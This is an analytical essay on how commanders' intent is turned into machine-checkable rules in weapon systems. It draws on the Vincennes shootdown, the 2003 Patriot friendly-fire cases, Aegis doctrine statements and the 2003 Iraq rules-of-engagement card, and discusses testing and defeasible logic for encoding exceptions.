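Hew first suspected that the design of the *Vincennes*'s command centre had led the whole team to shuffle symbols without thinking about what they meant, like the man in the room. To show that, he would have had to know what the team was thinking, so he settled for a narrower claim about what happens when people and machines pass information to each other.

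Rogers presumably meant something like "the aircraft coming towards us". He turned that meaning into a number to pass it on, which Hew calls a down conversion. The operator needed to do the up conversion, working out which aircraft Rogers meant, but typed the digits instead.

The radio warnings had a similar flaw, though Hew does not discuss them. The crew addressed the airliner by its course, speed and altitude, and at one point as an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard these warnings would have had little reason to think they were meant for him. The investigators recommended that warnings include the aircraft's Mode III code, which pilots set themselves and would recognise.

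Hew is mainly concerned with moral agency, a person's fitness to receive praise or blame. He says that to keep it, a commander must work with what the symbols mean and have some way to find out whether they are true. If a system's design prevents this, the people who designed or approved the system may bear some of the responsibility, though Hew knows of no settled method for dividing it.

The second condition depends on the kind of sensor. Hew distinguishes sensors that extend the human senses, such as a video camera, from sensors that infer objects, such as radar. A person watching a camera feed decides what is there, whereas radar software has already inferred an object by the time a symbol appears. A camera changes from the first kind to the second when somebody adds face-detection software.

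A person watching through a camera may notice something they weren't told to look for. But the radar operators on the *Vincennes* could not tell how large a contact was, so an airliner looked the same to them as a much smaller fighter. Visibility was eight to ten miles, and no American aircraft was close enough to identify the contact by sight. Hew accepts sensors that infer objects, which air defence can hardly do without, as long as commanders can check them.

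IFF doesn't fit neatly into either class. The reply comes from an aircraft's transponder, so the ship's software doesn't have to infer the identity, but somebody did have to infer which aircraft had sent it.

### If Searle is wrong

Hew accepts Searle's view of the man in the room without defending it, and many philosophers reject it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies. According to one, the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics think this begs the question, because a man running a second mind in his head might have no access to what it understood.

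In the robot reply, the computer has cameras and limbs, so its symbols depend on things it can see and handle. Searle responded that the man would only receive more meaningless shapes, some of them from a camera. Another objection is that people judge whether others understand by their behaviour, and should judge machines the same way. Rapaport (2017), in *Semantics as Syntax*, goes further and argues that suitable kinds of symbol manipulation can amount to understanding language.

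If the systems reply is right, it weakens Hew's claim about moral agency, because one sailor typing digits without thinking would not show that the command team as a whole had failed to understand what the digits meant.

His practical advice doesn't depend on Searle's argument, however. Unlike the man in the room, the sailor who typed 4474 understood English and knew what an aircraft was, yet he could still fetch data on the wrong one. A machine that understood language would have done the same if it had received only the number. Even a program without any understanding could have caught the error by comparing positions, because the captain was asking about a contact 20 miles to the north-north-east and track 4474 was 110 miles to the south-east. Range and bearing appeared whenever an operator called up a track, so the check would have needed only arithmetic.

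Somebody would have had to think of that check beforehand. But people who keep in mind what a symbol is for can sometimes notice a mismatch that no designer foresaw, and this seems a better reason for Hew's advice than any argument about whether computers have minds.

### What the computers had right

The ship's recorded data show that the airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and that it replied only in the civil mode. The military reply had appeared on a separate indicator, whose readings did not always go into the track files. The central computers never linked that reply to the airliner. The US Department of Defense report concludes that Aegis worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

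The investigators blamed the gap between the data and the crew's reports largely on stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to the story they expect. The sailor who reported the aircraft descending had a console that showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same information on his console but passed the report on without looking down at it. In Hew's terms, both men had the means to check the altitude and did not use them.

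Operator error is too simple an explanation. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers relied on could not show altitude, and the IFF indicator did not follow the contact an operator had selected. The report recommended that the Navy look into changing both. Nobody was disciplined, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said in August 1988 that the Navy would modify the cruisers' displays.

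Senior officers disagreed about whether the mistakes had changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably had not. He argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used civil codes and followed civilian air routes, so a correct IFF reading would not have proved the contact harmless, which supports Crowe's view of the label. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He seems to be right, because a steady climb was one of the few signs that the aircraft was not attacking.

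### With nobody to ask "which aircraft?"

The *Vincennes* is an awkward precedent for an autonomous weapon because its worst errors arose where people handled the data. The computers correctly merged the airliner's two tracks and kept the stray military reply out of the airliner's file. A weapon whose software used the hidden storage number throughout would not have made the 4474 mistake. The case could reasonably be used to argue for more automation.

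The case also doesn't show that a person on the spot will ask the right question. One officer on the *Vincennes* called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the *Sides*, a less advanced ship, some of the crew took the contact for an airliner. Cox writes that the *Sides*'s captain reached the same conclusion but kept it to himself because he assumed Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. Human judgment did delay the shot, however. Rogers had announced he would fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the *Vincennes* had detected no radar signals from a fighter.

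Even if every symbol had been attached to the right aircraft, the software could not have measured hostility. It had a contact that was closing on the ship, climbing, replying in a civil mode and ignoring warnings. A weapon acting alone would need a rule for that combination, and whether it fired would depend on how broadly the rule defined a threat.

Such a weapon also cannot use Hew's remedy once it is operating. The commander's meaning is turned into symbols when someone writes the rules, and nobody turns the symbols back into meaning before the weapon fires. The designer has to supply a substitute, such as a rule that withholds fire when a track's number has just changed, or when its reported identity and its position come from different places. Testing would have to cover the links between records as well as the sensors, since the radar was working very well on 3 July. A useful trial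 would have an allied ship join the network mid-engagement with a reused track number.

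## Patriot and Aegis: air-defence rules set before the battle

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. Sailors on the *Vincennes* had attached other aircraft's data to an airliner, but the Patriot's computer seems to have tracked the right aircraft and measured its flight correctly. It classed the Tornado as a missile because the Tornado met the conditions that engineers had written for missiles.

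Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. The Army fielded it in 1984 and later upgraded it to engage short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. In Iraq, ballistic missiles were its only assigned targets, though a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

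There were also three friendly-fire incidents. Two days after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts friendly fire as three of Patriot's 12 engagements, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not shoot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts two of 11, which better measures how often Patriots fired at friendly aircraft. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after the war.

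### From flight path to launch

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was a little below 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their computer identified hostile missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF signal. The Tornado's descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and the aircraft did not reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired at what their display showed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

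The exact thresholds are not public, but in outline the logic was:

```
IF track.profile MATCHES anti_radiation_missile
   AND track.iff_reply == none
THEN track.class = "anti_radiation_missile"

IF track.class == "anti_radiation_missile"
   AND track.heading TOWARDS battery
THEN crew may fire in self-defence
```

The computer applied the first rule, and people applied the second, a rule of engagement whose condition depended on a label the computer had already assigned. The crew followed their rules of engagement, but the board of inquiry concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the computer had misclassified it.

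The commander wanted the battery to defend itself against missiles attacking it. The software used two proxies to identify such missiles: their flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification signal. An aircraft coming in to land with a broken transponder could match both.

### Criteria for missiles worldwide

The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

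Broad criteria are understandable in a system that the Army might send anywhere, since a battery that fails to recognise a missile may not survive. But every missile type added to the list enlarges the set of speeds, heights and dive angles that count as hostile. If the software uses simple ranges, the problem is worse, because ranges wide enough for both a fast, steep missile and a slower, shallower one also cover combinations that neither missile flies but some friendly aircraft may. The criteria did not take into account which missiles Iraq was likely to have, though an officer in Kuwait could have named them.

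The second proxy was the lack of an IFF reply. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to anyone during the mission. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder will reply. There were procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

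Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. The board counted this as a contributory factor. However, the codes would probably have made no difference if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The poor connection may also have been why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. The Defense Science Board found that systems generally did not share and match their tracks as people assumed, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

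US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to the US military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. But transponders sometimes fail, and the Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises. A rule that is safe only when every friendly transponder works will eventually target a friendly aircraft if enough of them fly past.

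### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, against nine ballistic missile engagements. Suppose that a classifier correctly flags 99 per cent of missiles, and that it examines each friendly flight once. Write *M* for the number of missiles, *N* for friendly flights, *d* for the chance of flagging a missile and *f* for the chance of wrongly flagging a friendly flight. Then:

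```
share of alarms that are false = fN / (dM + fN)
```

With the numbers from Iraq and three invented error rates, the results are:

| Friendly flights wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 8.9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 4% |

Four out of five alarms from a classifier that is right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights would be false. In a different war, with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, the same classifier would produce about 495 correct alarms and probably no false ones. The rule and its error rates are the same in both wars, so checking the software against its specification would not reveal the difference.

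One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower airspace, which is much more crowded. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but did not suit the war in Iraq.

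The table probably understates how hard the problem was. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, several could observe the same flight, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. These were not independent tests, however, because a Tornado with a failed transponder would not reply to any battery that interrogated it.

A second condition helps only as much as it is reliable. If one friendly flight in 100 resembles a missile, one in 100 fails to answer, and the two are unrelated, then one flight in 10,000 meets both conditions. If one in ten fails to answer, the rate rises to one in 1,000, the worst case in the table.

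The nine real missiles were ballistic, but the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Neither the British nor the American summary mentions Iraq firing any anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, *M* was zero for that category, and every anti-radiation alarm had to be false, however accurate the classifier was.

Tighter criteria usually miss more missiles. If *d* fell from 99 to 90 per cent, the expected number of missed missiles would rise from about 0.1 to 0.9 out of nine. The coalition feared chemical warheads, and one could have killed far more people than the two Patriot shootdowns did. A commander might reasonably accept some false alarms to avoid that, but needs to base the decision on numbers for the current war.

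### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Crews therefore left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

A Patriot system shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement. According to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

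This was a failure of grounding, since the track matched no real object, followed by a misunderstood order. To a person, "ready" means prepared to act on a further order, but in the software it was the last condition left before launch. A safeguard that people had added outside the software therefore turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. Raglan's order at Balaclava left out facts that his reader could not see, and here the missing fact was a switch setting that the tactical director either did not know or forgot in the rush.

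An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so this nearly removed Patriot from the war, though there were no more missiles to shoot at.

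### Was the training at fault?

The crews arguably should have caught these mistakes, and there is good evidence that the Army had not prepared them to. According to Hawley, after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut its Patriot crews' experience and training, drilled them by rote and taught them to trust the system without question. The British board also listed firing doctrine and training among the causes. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. A more sceptical crew might have saved the aircraft without any change to the criteria.

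But the training had the same defect as the criteria. The board found that it had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. The crew also had only a minute, no IFF reply and almost no outside information, so it is not obvious what grounds a better-trained crew would have had for overruling the computer. Hawley doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script.

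Ding looks further back, to how the Army bought the software. Its contractor, Raytheon, worked in a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing, and soldiers gave feedback only near the end, when changes were expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this or told operators about it in training. Ding also describes an earlier failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Patriot did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

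Ding's explanation covers the known defects well but is less convincing for the worldwide criteria. Soldiers consulted in the 1980s could not have told Raytheon which missiles Iraq would have in 2003. The Army needed somebody who could narrow the criteria just before the war.

The argument from training is also of little help to anyone designing a weapon that works alone, because under that argument the rule needed a person to correct it. Hawley observes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. A weapon with no crew would apply the rule uncorrected.

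### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

The US Navy's Aegis system, which the *Vincennes* also carried, gives its operators more say over the rules than Patriot does. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, puts the two systems in the same class because both can select and engage targets on their own while a person watches and can override them. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the Navy designed Aegis to stop large raids of Soviet anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once. Nobody has time to write rules during such a raid, so the captain and crew set and test "doctrine statements" beforehand. These are if-then rules suited to where the ship is and what the crew expects to meet.

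The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use, but some open documents show their general form. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of ship combat systems, refers to a function through which people enter doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats and the tactical environments". It does not mention Aegis by name in that passage. A statement thus needs at least a condition that describes a threat and a reaction for the system to take. An invented example might read:

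```
WHILE ship INSIDE patrol_area
IF track.speed > 500 knots
   AND track.altitude < 200 feet
   AND track.closing == true
   AND track NOT INSIDE friendly_corridor
THEN assign missile; alert officer; wait for approval
```

The last line sets how much the machine may do unaided. It could instead have the system fire unless somebody stops it, which the Navy calls command by negation. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, told The War Zone in *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start, and that its use depends on how much crews trust it. He added that newer versions show operators the probabilities or reasons behind a decision, though a person often has no time to take part. Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few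 chances to influence it.

Captains also put some of this in writing for their officers. *Battle Orders*, a set of Navy course slides, advises captains to state their engagement criteria, their pre-planned responses and how much latitude the officer who releases weapons has. The same captain can therefore explain the purpose to the crew and approve the condition in the machine, which leaves far fewer steps between intent and rule than Patriot had between Raytheon and Kuwait.

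Local knowledge can reduce false alarms. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. If nine in ten friendly flights kept to such corridors and the rule ignored tracks inside them, the 41 false alarms in the first row of the table would fall to about four, with no improvement in the classifier. In 2003 the Tornado's return procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries. An enemy who learned where the corridors were could send missiles down them, so the corridors would have to change from time to time.

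A doctrine statement still uses speed and height as proxies for hostility, even if the captain knows which airways cross the area and who else is flying that day. That knowledge also goes out of date as the ship moves. The two systems' records cannot be compared fairly, because few ships have fought under as much friendly air traffic as the Patriots did in Iraq.

Testing a statement is harder than writing one. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, describes Aegis testing that moves from desktop simulations to land-based sites, linked facilities and live trials at sea. These tests can show that the software works, but they cannot cover a condition that a crew adds months later. A crew could replay recent air traffic through a new statement, with the weapons disconnected, and count the friendly aircraft it would have engaged. If 1,000 flights produced no false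 alarms, the crew could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below three in 1,000. At three in 1,000, a war with 41,000 friendly flights would still produce 123 false alarms.

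## A rules of engagement card from Iraq, 2003: exceptions within exceptions

The conditions in an Aegis doctrine statement can form a simple list, all of which a track must meet. Rules for soldiers on the ground tend to have exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. In 2003 the commander of the coalition's land forces issued a laminated card of such rules to every US soldier and marine in Iraq. Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reprints the text, which dates from 31 January, seven weeks before the invasion.

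### Three lines of the card in code

Once an order had declared enemy military and paramilitary forces hostile, rule 1 allowed troops to attack them, subject to five instructions. Rule 1a required positive identification, defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked it had to ask the next higher commander. Rule 1b prohibited attacks on anyone who had surrendered or was out of the fight through sickness or wounds. Rule 1c prohibited strikes on civilians, hospitals, mosques, monuments and other cultural sites except in self-defence.

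Rule 1d prohibited firing into "civilian populated areas or buildings" unless the enemy was using them for military purposes or a soldier had to fire in self-defence. Rule 1e gave similar protection to roads, bridges, dams and commercial stores, but also allowed attacks ordered by a commander.

Three of these might look like this in code:

```
barred_1a = not positive_id
barred_1c = (civilian or protected_site) and not self_defence
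barred_1d = (populated_area or building) and not (enemy_use or self_defence)
```

A weapon could fire only if all three came out false. Even these lines require choices that the card leaves open. "Civilian populated areas or buildings" could cover any building, only civilian buildings, or only buildings with civilians in them. The code takes the first option, so it protects an abandoned factory. The word "them" in the first exception is a bigger problem. If a mortar crew sets up in one courtyard, the enemy is using that building, but arguably also the neighbourhood, and the second interpretation removes the protection from every house in it. The first exception also starts with "unless" and the second with "or if", so a very literal program might conclude, as no soldier would, that soldiers must not fire if they need to in self-defence.

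The rules also have to work together. Suppose the enemy stores ammunition in a mosque but nobody is shooting from it. Rule 1d no longer bars the shot, but 1c still does, because its only exception is self-defence. The code above therefore keeps the mosque off limits. A programmer who took the "unless" in 1d as permission to fire would find that the two rules contradict each other.

"Unless" probably does not in itself give permission to fire when the exception applies. Nadathur and Lassiter, in *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, tested how people interpret sentences that combine "unless" with "every" or "no", and concluded that "X unless Y" does not in itself mean that X is false when Y is true. "Do not fire unless the enemy is using it" can therefore lift one ban while leaving others in force.

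Rule 1a has no exception for self-defence, although rule 2 authorises deadly force to protect oneself and one's unit. A programmer who applied 1a to every shot would prevent the weapon from firing back at a gunman it could not identify.

### Words that need a judgment

Somebody has to interpret more than a dozen expressions in rules 1 to 1e before a program can test them.

| Rule | Wording | What somebody has to judge |
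|---|---|---|
| 1 | "paramilitary forces" | whether a man in civilian clothes belongs to one |
| 1a | "reasonable certainty" | how sure is sure enough |
| 1a | "legitimate military target" | whether the law allows the attack |
| 1b | "surrendered", "out of battle" | whether a man lying still is wounded, hiding or waiting |
| 1c | "civilians", "cultural sites" | who and what counts |
| 1c–1e | "self-defense", "necessary" | whether an attack is coming, and whether anything less would stop it |
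| 1d | "civilian populated" | how many people make an area populated, and at what hour |
| 1d | "military purposes" | whether a radio on the roof or a soldier asleep indoors is enough |
| 1d | "Minimize collateral damage" | how much harm to accept for this target |
| 1e | "hostile force", "if possible" | whether damaging a bridge would do instead of destroying it |

Officers in Iraq replaced some of these with proxies. According to Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War*, Colonel Perkins of the Third Infantry Division counted three things as hostile intent: firing at a soldier, carrying a weapon, and driving towards US forces at high speed. A machine could measure the last quite well, but a frightened family might also drive fast. But some of his junior soldiers said that on 7 April, during the advance into Baghdad, their immediate superiors told them to assume that all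 targets were hostile. Perkins suggested that they had misinterpreted their guidance.

The division put part of the protection for civilians into software by programming its artillery batteries with a list of 12,700 sites, such as schools, mosques and hospitals, that they could not fire on without a manual override. The list covered particular buildings but not residential neighbourhoods, so it left out the "civilian populated areas" of rule 1d. Gunners generally needed somebody to see the target before they fired. When answering enemy artillery, however, they accepted a radar fix, which showed where the shells came from but not who lived there. The lawyers who reviewed such strikes relied on pre-war population figures. Human Rights Watch concluded that cluster weapons fired into populated areas were among the main causes of civilian casualties in the war, and recommended adding inhabited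 neighbourhoods to the list.

The British had a similar list, but a British colonel said his gunners could not fire on a listed site, no matter who was inside. The American rule allowed an override but left the conditions for using it to a person's judgment.

Forms have the same difficulty as code. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints a US form, the *Populated Area Targeting Record*, used for deciding whether to fire into an inhabited place. It has fields for the time, the grid coordinates and the type of target, followed by a blank line for "Importance to Mission". An officer can get the coordinates from a map but has to judge the importance. The division's chief lawyer told Human Rights Watch that nobody had a standard for how many civilian lives equal one American life.

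### "Unless" twice

Either of the two exceptions in rule 1d is enough on its own. A sentence is harder to encode when one exception might qualify another, as in this invented rule: "Do not fire at a building, unless the enemy is using it, unless civilians are inside."

Most people would take the second "unless" as an exception to the first, so that the presence of civilians restores the ban. But the sentence could also be listing two separate exceptions, and then civilians inside would permit fire. Write B for "the target is a building", E for "the enemy is using it" and C for "civilians are inside":

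```
reading_1 = (not B) or (E and not C)
reading_2 = (not B) or E or C
```

| B | E | C | Exception to the exception | Two separate exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | fire allowed | fire allowed |
| no | no | yes | fire allowed | fire allowed |
| no | yes | no | fire allowed | fire allowed |
| no | yes | yes | fire allowed | fire allowed |
| yes | no | no | hold fire | hold fire |
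| yes | no | yes | **hold fire** | **fire allowed** |
| yes | yes | no | fire allowed | fire allowed |
| yes | yes | yes | **hold fire** | **fire allowed** |

The readings differ in two rows, both with civilians inside a building. They agree in the first four rows because the rule restricts only fire at buildings, so some other rule would have to protect a bus.

No commander would want the second reading here, but the ambiguity matters because a rule with the same grammar can require that reading. In "Do not fire at a building, unless the enemy is using it, unless your commander orders it," the sensible reading is two separate exceptions, much as in rule 1e. A program therefore cannot select the right structure from grammar alone. It also needs information about what commanders want, namely that they want to spare civilians and expect soldiers to follow orders. A present-day language model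 would probably select the right structure in both cases, but somebody should still write that structure down where the commander can check it.

People make mistakes even with unambiguous conditions. Shape of Code's *How should involved if-statement conditionals be structured?* (2020) describes an experiment in which software developers got 40 of 844 answers about if-conditions wrong, nearly 5 per cent. Negation is one source of difficulty. In a doctoral thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Baron asked 268 people to work out short pieces of code and found that their speed and accuracy depended on the kinds of negation and how they were combined. Expressions were easier when all or none of the variables were negated, but the first reading above negates only some of them. "Unless" may add to the difficulty. Byrne (2013), in *Latest discovery*, summarises reading-time experiments by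 Isabel Gómez-Veiga and colleagues in which people considered more possibilities for "unless" than for "if".

Layout also affects accuracy. In one experiment, 200 people studied the rules for awarding prizes in a tournament. Those given a table of outcomes understood the rules better than those given nested "if … then … else" paragraphs, especially on complex questions. But when people had to work out which conditions led to which action, *Structured tools and conditional logic* found that decision trees beat structured English, which in turn beat decision tables. In another experiment, step-by-step layouts beat prose for complex instructions only once people were used to them. The Third Infantry Division would have benefited from such practice, but its final rules of engagement arrived after the troops had moved to Kuwait, and some unclear points remained unresolved until the fighting began.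 None of these experiments involved people under fire, whose error rates could be much higher.

### Eleven tests instead of 1,024

A rule with *n* yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, so ten conditions give 1,024. A computer can test that many in moments, but somebody has to supply the right answer for each. Longer rules would take too long even to run. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) includes an exercise with 36 conditions, for which testing every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second. Few rules are this long. Of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems, roughly four in five had a single condition, but 77 had more than ten and two had at least 36.

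Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the aviation industry's compromise, and US certification guidance requires it for the most critical flight software. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which generally takes at least *n* + 1 tests, or 11 for ten conditions. A looser form called masking lets other conditions change too, if they cannot affect the result. It needs about 2√*n* tests, or seven for ten conditions, according to NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage Criterion*, found that masking detected errors almost as well and preferred it. NASA still wants *n* + 1 tests for safety-critical code, and advises engineers to remove requirements with several conditions where they can.

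Four tests are enough for the first reading of the invented rule:

| Test | B | E | C | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | fire allowed |
| 2 | yes | no | no | hold fire |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | fire allowed |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | hold fire |

Only B changes between tests 1 and 2, only E between 2 and 3, and only C between 3 and 4, and the answer changes each time. Now suppose a programmer makes a mistake and writes:

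```
fire = (not B) or (E != C)
```

The symbol `!=` means "differs from". This version passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full coverage, but it still fires at a building with civilians inside and no enemy, a combination that none of the tests included. Chilenski acknowledges that MC/DC cannot guarantee finding every error. With ten conditions, 11 tests leave 1,013 combinations untested.

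A programmer who believes the second reading is correct will base both the code and the expected answers on it, so every test will pass. MC/DC does force him to include a building with civilians inside, because C makes no difference anywhere else, and someone then has to write "fire allowed" next to that case. A lawyer or commander would probably spot the error at once, which is a good reason to have one of them fill in the answers. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues more generally that lawyers and engineers must work out the legal requirements together from the start of a weapon's development. The expected answers can also be wrong when the code is right. In one example in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the encoded rules were correct but their tests were not.

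Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement the programmer left out. If nobody encoded rule 1b, a weapon that shoots men who have surrendered could pass every such test. A mathematical proof has the same limit, even if it covers a whole mission.

### Ten judgments at 95 per cent

In the field, sensors and classifiers have to determine the values of B, E and C, which are given in tests of the logic. If software judges each of ten conditions correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, it would have to judge each one correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time.

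The 40 per cent figure overstates the share of wrong decisions, because not every misjudgment changes the decision. With the first reading of the invented rule and the same 5 per cent error rate, a weapon would wrongly allow fire about 9.5 per cent of the time at a building that held both enemy fighters and civilians. At a family home with no enemy inside, it would do so about 5 per cent of the time, nearly always because it failed to recognise the building, since "not a building" is enough to permit fire. A more cautious rule would require positive evidence that the target was lawful.

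The assumption that the judgments are independent is also doubtful, because smoke that hides the civilians may hide the building too. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that all ten judgments are right is higher than 60 per cent, but when the software fails, it may get several of them wrong at once.

### Rules that yield to stronger rules

Programmers often handle exceptions through the order of the rules. The software goes down a list and acts on the first line whose condition holds:

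```
1. building and civilians  -> hold fire
2. building and enemy_use  -> fire allowed
3. building                -> hold fire
4. anything else           -> fire allowed
```

This gives the first reading. If somebody swaps lines 1 and 2, the program allows fire at a building that holds both enemies and civilians, though each line still looks reasonable on its own. Anyone adding a rule has to find the right place for it among the others.

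The 2003 card did not rank its rules. The US Army manual *FM 3-06.11* reproduces a card from Operation Just Cause, the 1989 invasion of Panama, under which the operation plan prevailed wherever it conflicted with the card. That provision does not resolve conflicts between two rules on the same card.

Defeasible logic, which researchers use to represent law, states the ranking separately from the rules. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion that holds unless a rule at least as strong opposes it. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates this with birds. Birds typically fly, and birds with broken wings typically don't. If nobody ranks these two rules, the logic draws no conclusion about a bird with a broken wing, but if the second outranks the first, the bird cannot fly. Exceptions to exceptions fit naturally into this scheme, as *Stable Normative Explanations*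 (2023) notes. The invented rule becomes:

```
r0:                      => may_fire
r1: building             => not may_fire    (r1 beats r0)
r2: building, enemy_use  => may_fire        (r2 beats r1)
r3: building, civilians  => not may_fire    (r3 beats r2)
```

All four rules apply to a building with both enemies and civilians inside. A stronger rule overrides each of the two that permit fire, r0 and r2, so the weapon holds fire. To encode the second reading, someone would have to write `may_fire` as the conclusion of r3, which a commander could notice without knowing any logic.

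If the writer forgets to specify that r3 overrides r2, the two rules block each other and the logic proves neither conclusion. The designer therefore has to choose whether the weapon holds fire unless the logic proves permission, or fires unless the logic proves a ban.

A building that the sensors cannot see into raises the same problem as the closed ambulances at the bridge. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, a guide to the legal programming language L4, argues for keeping exceptions separate partly because this shows who has to prove what. In court, the party resisting a claim usually has to establish the exception. As written, r3 needs evidence that civilians are present. Adding the condition `known_empty` to r2 would reverse the burden by requiring evidence that the building is empty.

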